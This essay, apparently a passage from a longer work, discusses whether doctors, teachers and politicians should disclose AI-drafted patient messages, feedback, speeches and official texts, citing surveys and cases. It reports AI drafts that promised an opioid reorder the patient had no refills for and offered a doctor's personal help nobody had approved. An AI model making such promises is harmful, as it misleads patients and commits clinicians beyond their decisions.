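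### Suicide, opioids and bad news

Cavalier and colleagues expected people to accept AI more readily in a message about a refill than in one about a lung mass, but the AI label lowered ratings by about the same amount in both cases. They suggest that patients hadn't yet formed views about where AI belongs, or that the sample was too small to show a difference. The scan results were fairly good news, so the survey didn't test how patients would react to AI drafting a cancer diagnosis.

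In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, patients in focus groups welcomed AI for reminders and summaries of results, but were less comfortable with AI interpreting results or recommending treatment without a clinician's input. They also wanted hospitals to mark AI messages clearly. One said, "I want to know upfront if this is summarizing or interpreting my results."

Tai-Seale compared AI drafts for several difficult messages at UC San Diego with the replies that staff actually sent. The sample isn't representative. A woman called Caroline in the slides wrote that her mother had attempted suicide, and asked about her mother's treatment, how to support her father and whether to go back on medication herself. The draft answered each question in general terms and ended with an offer of personal help from the doctor. Staff instead sent a notice asking her to phone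 a triage nurse and listing the opening hours. Two days later a nurse wrote to say how sorry she was and gave her a crisis line number.

The draft was kinder than the first reply, but it offered a doctor's help before any doctor had decided to give it. Labeling the draft as AI-written wouldn't make the offer sincere. If the doctor does want to help, she can write a sentence saying so herself.

In another case, the AI's draft was better than the reply the staff sent. A patient objected, at length and in obvious pain, to how the clinic had summarised her life. The draft acknowledged what she had overcome and offered an appointment. The staff's reply warned that she could lose access to the portal if she misused it. Without AI, patients often get a stock paragraph from a busy clinic, so telling them that a person wrote their message doesn't guarantee that they got much attention either.

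A third draft was dangerous. A patient had asked for more Percocet, an opioid painkiller, and the draft reply included a promise to reorder it, although he had no refills left and his record listed an opioid agreement, which sets conditions for the prescription. The clinic didn't send the draft.

### Visit notes and what patients agree to

Hospitals also use AI scribes, which record the conversation at an appointment and draft the clinical note. The doctor edits and signs it. Other doctors will rely on the note, and the patient, though not its main reader, can usually see it in the portal.

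An AI scribe calls for consent as well as disclosure, because it records the patient's voice. About a dozen American states, including California, generally forbid recording a private conversation unless everyone agrees. Elsewhere, whether clinics ask depends largely on their own policy. But a patient can agree to be recorded without understanding that software will write the medical record. A doctor who asks, "May I record this so I can look at you instead of typing?" hasn't mentioned the software, or said who will keep the audio and for how long.

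*Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* surveyed 2,202 Stanford patients after visits with a scribe. For their next visit, 74% wanted the clinician to use it again and 19% did not. The respondents were mostly over 70, and 86% said they were interested in new technology, so other groups may be less willing. Even in this group, enough patients did not want the scribe that clinics have good reason to ask patients aloud instead of putting up a poster in the waiting room.

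In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that it had recorded his appointment without telling him and that his medical note falsely stated that he had agreed. Clinics could prevent false records of consent by having clinicians enter each patient's answer themselves, so that the software can't fill it in by default.

### Therapy

In therapy and emotional support, conversation is much of the treatment. The best-known case of undisclosed or partly disclosed AI in this area involves Koko, an online service where volunteers reply to strangers in distress. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that Koko had supported about 4,000 people with the help of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Volunteers could approve or edit the AI's drafts. Recipients rated the AI-drafted messages higher than those people wrote alone, and response times fell by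 half.

Koko withdrew the feature anyway. Morris said the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them, and he called simulated empathy "weird, empty". Critics accused him of experimenting on vulnerable people without their consent. He replied that the feature was opt-in and that people knew about it while it was live, which seems inconsistent with the claim that they learned of it later.

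As in the Duke survey, people preferred the AI's text but liked it less once they knew AI was involved. In Morris's account, though, knowing cancelled the whole benefit, perhaps because much of Koko's value is that a stranger took the trouble to write. Morris gave no figures for the change, so the case is better as an illustration than as a measurement.

Lawmakers have since concentrated on AI that replaces therapists. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapeutic communication with clients. Therapists may still use it for scheduling and notes, but if they record or transcribe a session for these purposes, they must tell the client in writing and get consent. A Utah law passed the same year requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

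These laws place fewer limits on a therapist who sends a client an AI-drafted message under her own name. The Illinois law seems to allow this in some cases, provided that she reviews any treatment recommendation. It also exempts peer support and religious counselling, so it probably doesn't cover a service like Koko or a pastor who answers a grieving parishioner with a chatbot's help.

### Does a doctor need to label words she has adopted?

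The case for telling patients rests mainly on autonomy. Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including its source, and that doctors already know much more than their patients and shouldn't widen the gap by hiding things. Disclosure can also prompt patients to ask useful questions. A patient who knows that software drafted her advice may ask whether the doctor remembered her kidney disease. Without disclosure, she might assume from the fluent writing that the doctor had.

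The main argument against disclosure is that a doctor who reads, corrects and signs a draft has made the words her own. Doctors have long pasted in stock paragraphs without telling anyone. According to *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review, UC San Diego's AI committee weighed this comparison before it chose disclosure. The comparison works well for a refill or a reminder to fast before a blood test. It works less well for advice, because patients can usually recognize a stock paragraph, whereas a paragraph about a patient's own scan and worries looks like evidence that somebody thought about her.

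Some doctors fear that a label will worry patients needlessly. The Duke results suggest that the effect is small, with usefulness ratings falling by less than a tenth of a point. Overloading patients with information is a more serious concern. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whose view Cavalier and colleagues discuss, argues that a bare notice means little to patients while a full explanation may overwhelm them. Patients will also stop reading the notice if every message carries the same one. Letting each patient choose whether to be told would avoid some of these problems, and Cavalier and colleagues consider that option ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice.

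Medical bodies mostly favour disclosure, with room for exceptions. In November 2024 the AMA adopted a policy that no AI system should produce communications on a doctor's behalf without the doctor's consent and final review. Under the same policy, AI-generated content for patients should carry a note disclosing the use of AI. Together, these provisions suggest that a message needs a label even if a doctor has reviewed it. But the report published with the policy, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, defines disclosure as telling people about AI that directly affects medical decisions. A hospital could therefore argue that most replies to refill requests need no label.

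Some commenters on an earlier draft had objected that disclosure would burden hospitals, turn into a form of informed consent and damage the relationship between patients and doctors. The AMA answered that disclosure only means telling people, without the paperwork that consent requires. According to the AMA's report, the American College of Physicians calls honesty about AI crucial but accepts that it may be less feasible when the AI is inside record systems, since doctors often don't know it is there. The AMA can't enforce its policy on hospitals. California's law on AI messages to patients exempts messages that a licensed clinician has reviewed.

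Doctors don't seem to see disclosure as a priority. The AMA's 2026 survey asked them to rank seven kinds of regulation by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. Clear rules on liability came first, and requirements to tell patients came last. The question was about doctors' own trust, so the ranking doesn't show that they oppose telling patients. Bruce (2026) reported in *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* that hospital leaders were still debating the matter in September 2026.

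### Wording the label

UC San Diego Health has labelled its AI drafts since it began using them in 2023. The notice reads "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the doctor's name. The committee reasoned that patients might notice a change in their doctor's style and doubt whether the replies were authentic. In *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (2025), members of the health system's staff wrote that hundreds of other institutions had since adopted the tool without clear guidelines on telling patients.

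Duke asked its patients which wording they preferred. Of the 893 people who ranked five labels, 33% put this one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." The only label to use the words "artificial intelligence" came first for 9% and last for 35%. It also claimed that AI helped Dr. T to care for the patient "more effectively", which may have struck some people as advertising. (The claim would be hard to support on time alone. At Memorial Hermann, drafts save nine seconds per result comment.)

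Cavalier and colleagues take the result as a preference for brevity, but the winning label, which Duke was adopting when they published, was also the only one that credited Dr. T with writing the message. If AI composed most of the message, that credit is false, and "support" plays down the AI's part much as "editorial assistance" played down the ghostwriters' part in the hormone articles. People ranked the labels by how comfortable each made them feel with Dr. T's use of the tools, and a hospital that chooses its label this way will tend to pick the one that reveals least.

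UC San Diego's notice is more honest because it says that software generated part of the text. But "generated automatically" could also describe an appointment reminder, and "edited" is untrue whenever a doctor sends a draft unchanged. The software can detect whether the doctor changed the draft, so it could insert either "read" or "read and edited".

A better label might be: "AI drafted this reply. I checked it against your record and changed it where needed. Write back if anything seems wrong." It is short, names AI, and invites the patient to report mistakes. A doctor can sign it only if she has checked the record. If that takes too long for a message about a refill, she can type "Sure, will send it over now" herself and needs no label. For a frightening scan or a death in the family, she should phone or write a few sentences in her own words.

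## What should students and parents be told about AI in teachers' work?

Hospitals debate whether doctors should tell patients about AI, but in education the duty to disclose falls mostly on students. They usually have to declare AI use in their coursework, while their teachers often don't have to declare theirs. *Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty* (2026) reports a small survey of data science instructors in which 83% let students use AI on chosen tasks if they disclosed it, and the rest banned AI use. A 2026 University of British Columbia survey of its faculty found that 97% told students the rules for student use. Some teachers enforce such rules with AI detectors, which sometimes flag students who wrote every word themselves.

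Students seem to want both students and teachers to be open about using AI, according to a 2024 study by Luo that Glessmer cites. In a survey of 156 students analysed in *To Use or Not to Use* (Gao, Zhang and Chen, 2026), 56% thought they should be allowed to use AI in assignments, but only 37% accepted teachers using it to grade them. About a quarter wanted to use AI themselves but did not want teachers to grade with it.

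There is a decent defence of treating teachers' use of AI differently from students'. A student's essay is evidence of what the student can do, and AI wording spoils that evidence. A worksheet isn't evidence of anything about the teacher, and it is good if it teaches. Mark Erlenwein, a New York principal interviewed in *Should Teachers Disclose When They Use AI?* (Langreo, 2024), points out that he doesn't credit Excel for helping with his budget. An instructor quoted in *AI Academy* (2025) asks how AI differs from publishers' banks of exam questions.

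But this defence covers only part of a teacher's work. Grades, references and comments on essays are also evidence, because people take them to show that the teacher read the work and what she thought of it.

### Comment banks and self-drafted references

Long before chatbots, teachers signed reports containing sentences they hadn't written. Comment banks, which are lists of ready-made sentences for school reports, help a teacher with 150 pupils finish on time. Parents who compare two children's reports can often spot the stock phrases. The teacher still has to choose the sentence that fits each pupil. A teacher who gives a chatbot a name and a mark can skip that choice, and the resulting paragraph will look more personal than the stock sentence.

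Some busy professors ask students to draft their own recommendation letters, then edit and sign them. The admissions committee reads such a letter as the professor's opinion, but as with Wyeth's hormone articles, the hidden writer has a stake in the outcome. A chatbot has no such stake, but every true detail about the student has to come from the professor's notes. An AI-drafted letter may well be more honest than one the student wrote if those notes are full. Otherwise, the chatbot will fill the gaps with generic praise.

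### What teachers use AI for, and whether they say so

Three surveys of schoolteachers and UBC's survey of its faculty gave fairly consistent results, with one clear exception. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 62% of 545 American teachers had used AI for their work. In the National Education Union's *State of education* survey of 9,408 teachers in English state schools, 76% used AI, up from 53% a year earlier. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reported on polls of between 8,000 and 10,000 English teachers in late 2025.

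| Survey | Percentages are of | Lesson material | Messages and reports | Marking or feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, US, spring 2026 | teachers who had used AI | 69% study guides and quizzes, 52% lesson plans | 41% messages to parents or reports | 15% |
| Wespieser, England, late 2025 | teachers who had used AI | 54% lesson plans, 50% quizzes | 41% letters to parents, 39% school reports | 46% |
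| National Education Union, England, February 2026 | all teachers | 61% resources, 41% lesson plans | – | 7% |
| UBC, Canada, early 2026 | faculty who had used AI | 59% course materials | 17% student emails | 18% drafting feedback, 7% grading |

Ipsos's figures imply that about a quarter of all American teachers have used AI for reports or messages to parents, and fewer than a tenth for grading or feedback. In English primary schools, 55% of teachers who use AI have used it to write reports.

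The two English figures for marking, 46% and 7%, can't both describe the same thing. The 7% is a share of all teachers rather than of AI users, but that explains very little of the gap, since it equals only about 9% of users. Wespieser also concludes that most use is for tasks other than marking, and doesn't list marking in a summary of the most common tasks, where 46% would have put it near the top. The lower figure is more believable, and it fits the American and Canadian ones.

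It is much harder to establish how many teachers tell students or parents, because few surveys cover it. The nearest figure measures opinion. In spring 2024 the research centre of Education Week, an American newspaper, surveyed 1,183 teachers, principals and district leaders. Langreo reported that 80% saw no need to tell students or parents about using AI to plan a lesson, and most said the same about creating assignments and building assessments. One Louisiana teacher reasoned that parents don't know which websites she takes materials from either. That comparison is fair for a worksheet, but it doesn't help decide whether to disclose AI use in a letter home about a child.

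### What teachers in Punjab kept for themselves

The most detailed evidence on how teachers draw these lines comes from a small interview study, *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026). The researchers interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan, between March and October 2026. They asked each teacher about specific tasks and sorted the answers into four levels of AI use, from none to a nearly finished draft.

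Nine of the 13 teachers would let AI write at least a draft of their lesson plans, and nine would let it do the same for quizzes. None would let it draft the learning objectives. Eleven refused to use it to encourage or comfort students.

Farooq and colleagues explain most of this by whether teachers could check the AI's output. Teachers gave AI a task when they could compare the result with a textbook, syllabus or marking scheme that defined a correct answer. One teacher had AI write a twelve-question paper and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI because he knew how to identify the questions that didn't match.

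Three of the six government-school teachers refused to let AI mark quizzes, although this should be the easiest case because an answer key settles what is right. They thought checking was the teacher's own work, and one expected students to see AI marking as a shortcut. Four of the five private-school teachers would accept it, one of them only with the full marking scheme attached. A pupil gets the same score from an answer key whoever applies it, so the teachers who refused wanted to show students that a person had looked at their work.

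Farooq and colleagues also described two situations in which a teacher uses AI to draft feedback or mark a quiz and then checks it, and asked whether students should be told. One teacher said he would always tell them. Another marked with AI against a rubric and was willing to explain that, but still expected students to dismiss AI feedback as unhelpful. A third thought that parents who found out the school's messages were AI-written would conclude that it didn't care about their child. The one student cared mainly about whether the teacher had read the work. The student accepted AI wording if it conveyed the teacher's judgement, but not feedback pasted in unread, and saw finding out about undisclosed AI use as a reason to go to someone else for help.

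Farooq and colleagues conclude from this that people take disclosure as a sign of whether the teacher checked the AI's output. They recommend that a teacher say what she checked and changed, such as which marking scheme she used and which comments she rewrote.

That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. The study has one student and no parents, so nearly everything about how recipients react is a teacher's prediction. The researchers didn't watch anyone teach, and one of them did all the coding. They couldn't tell what six of the 13 teachers thought about comments on report cards. The teacher who expected students to dismiss anything involving AI may be right, because students in Schilke and Reimann's experiment trusted a professor less for disclosing AI grading.

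### Feedback with an AI label

Most controlled studies find that students think less of feedback when they are told it came from AI. At EPFL, a Swiss technical university, 457 students rated feedback on their work before and after learning whether it came from a person or from AI. They saw no difference in quality or friendliness beforehand, according to EPFL's *Students seem to prefer teacher feedback over AI feedback*. Afterwards, they either lowered their ratings of the AI feedback or raised their ratings of the human feedback. *Who Gives Feedback Matters* (Nazaretsky, 2025) reports that this held across academic levels, genders and fields of study. Before being told, about 60% guessed the source correctly, only a little better than chance.

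Disclosure may reduce students' trust mainly when feedback comes entirely from AI. *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback that 91 psychology students in Britain received from AI, from teaching assistants, and from teaching assistants with AI improving the text. When the students learned the sources, only the feedback written entirely by AI seemed less genuine to them. Telling students that AI polished a teacher's own comments therefore seems to do little harm to their trust.

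People might rate feedback lower if they think AI wrote it, and still use it. Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Expert or Peer?*, gave each of 273 German trainee teachers one unlabelled comment on a lesson goal, written by an expert, a fellow student or ChatGPT, and asked them to guess the source. Of those who got ChatGPT's feedback, only 36% recognised it, close to the one in three expected by chance. Those who thought a fellow student had written it rated it about 1.2 points more useful, on a ten-point scale, than those who recognised it. The quality of the feedback affected how many suggestions the trainees adopted, but their beliefs about its source made no detectable difference.

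The trainees had instructions to carry out the suggestions, which left little room for their beliefs to make a difference, so labels may still matter for learning.

In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) tested what happens when AI feedback is attributed to a human teacher. They gave 148 adults an online coding tutorial with feedback from the same AI model, and told about a third of them that it came from a human teaching assistant. Of that group, 46% didn't believe it, and they wrote simpler code and spent less time on the task than people who knew the feedback came from AI. If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who knew would have written the more complex code about 70% of the time. Those who believed the feedback came from a human worked longer than people who got equally slow feedback labeled as AI, although that result didn't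 meet the researchers' stricter threshold.

The comparison with the disbelievers was exploratory and rests on 23 people. The assistant also supposedly read each person's code and replied within a minute, which would make many people suspicious. Pupils who know their teacher may be more trusting. Still, the comparison suggests that when a teacher signs AI feedback and students don't believe the teacher wrote it, they can end up worse off than if it had been honestly labelled.

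Students also care whether their tutor is a person or an AI, even when the teaching is the same. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), 27 programming students had two tutoring sessions by text chat, one with a tutor presented as human and one with a tutor presented as AI. The same person was typing both times. The students thought the teaching was about equally good, but 11 of them questioned whether an AI could really care about or connect with them. Their median score for feeling connected to the tutor was 19 out of 24 for the "human" and 16 for the "AI", a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. Some found the "human" tutor more stressful because they worried about making mistakes in front of a person.

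### A refund claim and an apology

In February 2025 Ella Stapleton, a final-year business student at Northeastern University in Boston, found an instruction to ChatGPT left in her professor's lecture notes. His slides had garbled text, misspellings and pictures of people with extra body parts. The syllabus restricted students' use of AI. The New York Times reported that she complained to the business school and asked for the course's tuition back, a little over $8,000. The university refused after several meetings. The professor said he had put his existing teaching materials through several AI tools and wished he had looked at the results more closely.

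She complained about secrecy, a double standard and poor materials. A label would have addressed the secrecy, and perhaps some of the double standard, but the slides would have been just as bad. Her case was stronger on quality than on authorship, since a careful professor could have used the same tools and given her no cause for complaint.

Vanderbilt's Peabody College disclosed that it had used ChatGPT in its message about the Michigan State shooting, and students complained that nobody had cared enough to write it. After the associate dean, Nicole Joseph, apologised, the college's dean, Camilla Benbow, announced that Joseph and an assistant dean would step back from their work in the equity office during a review. Benbow also said that the email had skipped the usual checks. More checking might have caught the email's omissions, but it would not have addressed the students' objection.

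### Rules for staff

Many schools have no rules on AI use by students or teachers. Ipsos found that 33% of American teachers worked in schools with a formal policy on students' use of AI and 23% in schools with one on teachers' use. In England, 49% of teachers told the National Education Union that their school had no AI policy of any kind.

Existing policies differ. In March 2025, weeks after Stapleton found the notes, Northeastern adopted a policy that requires staff to attribute AI use and review the output for accuracy and appropriateness. England's Department for Education emphasises that whoever produces a document is responsible for its quality, whatever tool they used. It also tells schools to be open with pupils if AI tools process their personal data. Privacy gives parents a separate reason to know, because a teacher who has a chatbot draft a report may have typed in a child's name,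 marks and difficulties. The British exam boards' joint guidance lets teachers use AI to help mark coursework but requires a person to review all of the work and decide the mark.

Northeastern's rule comes closest to what students ask for, but "attribution" leaves open whether a line in the syllabus is enough. The exam boards' rule protects students better when a mark counts, because it makes clear who decided the mark. A ban is simpler but can fail. At one college in Punjab, the vice-principal banned teachers from using ChatGPT after an AI-assisted answer contradicted the textbook, but teachers kept using it informally and administrators used it for their own work.

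### Worksheets, marks and references

For lesson plans, slides and quizzes, students mainly need the content to be right. A teacher who has checked an AI-written worksheet against the textbook can hand it out without a label, and one sentence at the start of term about how she uses AI will satisfy most people who are curious. Model essays are an exception, which Erlenwein also makes. Students study them to see how a person approached the writing, so they should know if AI wrote them. Telling students more than honesty requires can also help them learn, since a teacher who shows how she corrected a chatbot's mistakes is teaching them to do the same.

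Students who get feedback rely on the teacher having read their work. If AI wrote much of the wording, she should tell them so and say what she did herself: "I read your essay and chose the three points. AI helped me write them up." Much of the value of this note is that she can't honestly sign it if she only skimmed the essay. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), students rated AI-assisted feedback as no less useful, and most of those interviewed couldn't tell which feedback had AI help. They still wanted a person overseeing it, but they can't check for themselves whether anyone is.

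Students need clearer information about AI in grading, because grades affect what happens to them next. Students interviewed for *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) were content with AI grading for practice but wanted a human to verify real grades. So before work is due, students should be told whether AI will suggest a mark, who decides it and how to have a person review it.

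A reminder to parents about a school trip needs no AI label. If a child is being bullied, though, the parents will read the teacher's letter for signs of how well she knows their child, so she will usually do better to write it herself, even if the writing is clumsy.

A reference letter consists almost entirely of the teacher's judgement, and the person relying on it has usually never met the teacher. A teacher can use AI to tidy the prose without misleading anyone. But if she can't say what the student did well without asking a chatbot or the student, she should decline to write the letter.

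## What should the public be told about AI in officials' speeches and decisions?

Nobody expects a president to cancel a speech because he can't write it, although a professor who can't say what a student did well should decline to write the reference. The public has known about political ghostwriters for decades and mostly doesn't mind them. But officials also sign court orders, benefit refusals and reports, and people rely on these documents to learn why the official decided as she did.

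### How speechwriting became respectable

Alexander Hamilton wrote most of George Washington's Farewell Address of 1796, working from Washington's instructions and an earlier draft by James Madison. Washington edited the result and copied it out himself. After both men had died, Hamilton's friends kept his drafts hidden to protect Washington's reputation, and his widow went to court to get them back.

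Historians usually count Judson Welliver as the first presidential speechwriter. He was a journalist whom Warren Harding hired as a "literary clerk" in 1921. Presidents still liked to be seen as writing their own speeches. Raymond Moley drafted Franklin Roosevelt's first inaugural address in 1933, Roosevelt copied it out by hand, and Moley threw his own draft into the fire. Roosevelt later attached a note to the handwritten copy saying he had written it in one evening at home.

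The secrecy then faded. Richard Nixon gave the White House a formal writing staff, and former speechwriters now publish memoirs. Peggy Noonan wrote the address Ronald Reagan gave after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Few official speeches are more personal than one mourning a national loss, yet the address's reputation hasn't suffered because her authorship is widely known.

John F. Kennedy's career shows the limits of public tolerance for ghostwriting. Ted Sorensen drafted many of his speeches, and nobody was embarrassed by it. But when a columnist said on television in 1957 that Kennedy hadn't written *Profiles in Courage*, which had just won him a Pulitzer Prize, Kennedy's lawyer made the network retract the claim. Sorensen admitted in his 2008 memoir that he had written a first draft of most of the chapters. Readers of a prize-winning book assume that the person named on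 the cover wrote it, an assumption that listeners don't make about a president's speech.

The convention of using speechwriters is honest partly because people know about it and partly because the politician adopts the words. He reads the speech, changes what he doesn't believe and delivers it in public, and voters can then hold him to its promises, whoever wrote them.

However, a false story is still false when an official adopts it as their own. In 1987 Joe Biden, then running for president, closed a debate with lines from the British politician Neil Kinnock, including the claim to be the first in his family to go to university. That wasn't true of Biden, and he didn't credit Kinnock, though he had on other occasions. He left the race within weeks.

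### Does the convention cover a chatbot?

Using a chatbot to draft a speech is partly like using a speechwriter. Someone who already assumes that staff wrote the speech loses little if the staff used software, and a politician can read and adopt an AI draft as well as a human one. In May 2023 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, read out part of a speech in parliament and then told members that ChatGPT had written it. They had little reason to complain, since she was making a point about the technology and told them within minutes.

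But the convention grew up around people who knew the speaker. Sorensen had worked for Kennedy for eight years by the time of the inauguration. A speechwriter like that knows what the politician thinks and can ask when unsure. A chatbot will supply a position on any subject, even if nobody in the office holds one, and a busy politician may adopt it because it is on the page. People also know that speechwriters exist, but they don't yet know which offices use AI to work out their positions.

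A fair extension would therefore be that a politician need not say that AI drafted an ordinary speech, as long as the position came from her or her staff and she read the text before giving it. Two cases from 2026 fall on opposite sides of that line, or close to it.

### The digital minister's speeches

Karsten Wildberger ran a group of electronics retailers before he became Germany's first federal minister for digital affairs in 2025. At first he conscientiously followed the old convention of giving speeches written by staff. According to heise online's *The real test is yet to come*, he stuck to the ministry's manuscripts and kept working on them at home at weekends.

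On 13 June 2026 the weekly DIE ZEIT published an investigation by three of its reporters. Schach (2026), in *»Das komfortable Gefühl einer in sich stimmigen Erzählung«*, reported that ChatGPT or a similar model had apparently written large parts of several of Wildberger's speeches, and two articles under his name in national newspapers. The reporters had run the texts through Pangram, software that estimates from the wording whether AI wrote a text. According to InternetUA's *Міністр цифровізації Німеччини виступав з промовою, яку майже повністю згенерував ШІ* (2026), Pangram rated 22 of 30 speeches as human, one as almost wholly AI, and seven as containing passages that were probably AI.

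| Text | Pangram's result | What the recipient did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, July 2025 | entirely AI | – |
| Four speeches to the Bundestag, the German parliament | passages of AI text | Left Party members put written questions to the government |
| Article in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung*, March 2026 | mostly AI | took it offline |
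| Article in *Handelsblatt*, April 2026 | almost entirely AI | took it offline, then restored it with a note about AI |

(Some agency reports date the Washington speech to 2024, but Wildberger wasn't a minister then.)

An AI detector's result isn't proof, but the ministry largely confirmed that AI was involved. According to Kurier's *Deutscher Digitalminister Wildberger ließ Reden und Gastbeiträge von KI schreiben* (2026), a spokesman said that staff had worked on the texts "with the support of AI" and that a human must always check, change and decide. The word "support" doesn't specify how much of the wording came from the software, which is still in dispute.

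The ministry hadn't told the newspapers about its use of AI. It explained that it regards AI as a support tool comparable to word processing, according to dpa's *German digital minister faces scrutiny for use of AI in official texts* (2026). That view fits poorly with one of the flagged speeches, *Zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI* (Wildberger, 2026), which the minister gave to the Bundestag on 20 March 2026 about a bill to enforce the EU's AI Act in Germany. He said AI is "no ordinary tool", because it reasons, plans and acts, and warned that children who outsource their thinking to chatbots lose creativity, resilience and moral judgement.

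The main problem is the two newspaper articles rather than the hypocrisy, because in both the ministry misled people by hiding AI authorship that mattered to them. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine* has a rule against publishing original articles that contain AI-generated text, so its editors would have wanted to know. The comparison with word processing doesn't help, since no newspaper bans word processors. *Handelsblatt* evidently cared too, since it put the article back only after checking it and adding the note, according to Kammer (2026) in *FAS nimmt Gastbeitrag von Digitalminister offline*.

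The speeches are harder to condemn. Members of the Bundestag know that ministries write ministers' speeches, and there is no evidence that Wildberger delivered a text he hadn't read. In osna.fm's *German Minister Defends AI Use in Speeches*, he said that the ideas, content and structure must come from a human, who always reviews the result and answers for it. If his staff followed that rule, the speeches roughly fit the convention that staff write what ministers deliver.

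The March speech opens with Wildberger's account of recently meeting a young founder from Munich whose first customer was an American company. There is no evidence that the meeting didn't happen, and a speechwriter could have given the anecdote to the software. But a chatbot can invent an encounter for a minister as easily as for a preacher, and listeners have only his word that this one took place.

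Outsiders also can't check whether the staff followed the rule. Left Party members asked which speeches AI had helped to write, with which model and prompts, and what the files recorded. Wildberger's own ministry replied for the government on 31 July that prompts and the depth of AI use are normally interim results of internal work, and that no further information was available (Bundesregierung, 2026). The members also quoted the ministry's earlier reply to a freedom-of-information request, which stated that Wildberger had not so far used chatbots as minister. In June the ministry's spokesman said that Wildberger does use AI as a working tool. Both statements can be true if he started in between, or if the reply left out his staff, but when the members asked him directly about official use, the government referred them to its general remarks.

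Wildberger probably stands out mainly because reporters checked. Speechwriters for leading German politicians told Markwardt (2026), in *Die Macht der Computer und die Ohnmacht der Politik*, that they have long been writing with AI, and Mario Voigt, the premier of Thuringia, had recently admitted using it in his communications.

### The aside in New Brunswick

In 2026, Bill Oliver, a member of the provincial legislature in New Brunswick, Canada, accidentally read a chatbot's aside aloud in the chamber. Chatbots often add remarks to the person who asked for a text, such as an offer to make it shorter or more formal, and these are easy to copy along with the text itself.

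Politicians read out stray instructions long before chatbots. In April 2024 President Biden read the word "pause" from his teleprompter in the middle of a line about four more years. That slip showed that somebody had thought about when the crowd would cheer, whereas a chatbot's aside shows that neither the politician nor any assistant had read that part of the text carefully enough to delete it.

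Oliver's mistake was therefore not reading his remarks before he delivered them. Hidden authorship matters much less, since legislators may well have had help with their prepared speeches. Disclosure wouldn't have fixed the problem, because even if Oliver had told the chamber at the start that AI had helped with his remarks, members would still have watched him find out what was in them as he spoke.

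The legislator may have had views on the subject and still pasted the text carelessly. But the convention that lets officials use speechwriters depends on the speaker adopting the words as his own, which he couldn't do with a sentence he hadn't seen.

### AI wording in parliaments and official statements

Slips like Oliver's reveal AI use only when someone is careless, so researchers look for statistical traces. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford (2025) compared word frequencies in several large collections of text with those of human and AI writing to estimate the share that AI had written or substantially modified. This method works better for a whole collection than for any one document. By late 2024 the estimated share was about 14% in United Nations press releases and 24% in corporate ones. Few people assume that a press release expresses one person's thought, so these figures suggest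 convenience more than deception.

In Britain, observers noticed a sharp rise in members of the House of Commons opening speeches with "I rise to speak", an American phrase that chatbots often use. Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative member, mocked his colleagues for it in the chamber in 2025. Phrase counts are weak evidence that AI wrote any particular speech, though. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often also became more common in unscripted talk after its release, so some members may be picking up the phrase from each other.

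Of all a representative's communications, letters to constituents are the most like those of a doctor or pastor. A constituent may write about her disabled son's benefits and receive a reply with the member's signature. Congressional offices have long employed staff to draft such replies, often from stock paragraphs, and some offices sign them by machine. Many constituents guess this, but others believe the member wrote to them personally and frame the letter.

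Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch (2023) tested how people react when AI writes a legislator's reply to them. AI drafts supervised by a human could satisfy people more than the generic automatic response that offices often send, but a bad draft could damage trust in the legislator. As with the patients at Duke, the AI drafts compared well partly because the usual reply was so poor.

The public may even prefer AI-written answers when nobody mentions AI. Steffen Herbold and colleagues (2024) took questions from a British television debate and had a language model answer in the style of the politicians who had appeared. A cross-section of the British public judged the imitations more authentic and relevant than the politicians' own answers. The comparison was uneven because the politicians had been speaking live, with no chance to revise. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a lack of complaints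 about undisclosed AI as consent.

Legislators can't easily tell when AI wrote a letter either. Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 7,000 American state legislators emails on policy questions, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails less often, but by under two percentage points. An office could soon be using AI to answer letters that AI wrote, with each side assuming that a person wrote the other's letter.

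### Why a decision needs the official's own reasons

Unlike a speech, which tells people what a politician stands for, an official decision changes somebody's situation, and the person affected usually has a right to know why. German administrative law requires a written decision to state the main factual and legal grounds that led the authority to make it. A justification that played no part in the decision doesn't meet this requirement, however good it is.

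American courts have reached a similar conclusion. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", which means that an official can't sign a ruling on evidence she hasn't considered. In 2019 it rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason appeared contrived. The government might have been entitled to add the question, but it couldn't justify doing so with an explanation written afterwards.

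A person who loses a case can appeal only against the reasons she is given, and if those aren't the real reasons, she will spend her appeal arguing against the wrong ones. Writing out the reasons also tests the decision, because judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write" and change their minds. A chatbot can write an opinion for either side, so a judge who has one write the opinion loses that warning.

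Law clerks already write the first drafts of rulings for most American federal judges, and the judges don't disclose it. The defence is again that the judge adopts the draft as her own, which holds if she decided the case, told the clerk why and checked that the draft gives those reasons. Courts seldom let anyone question a judge about whether she did, so the parties have to rely on her signature.

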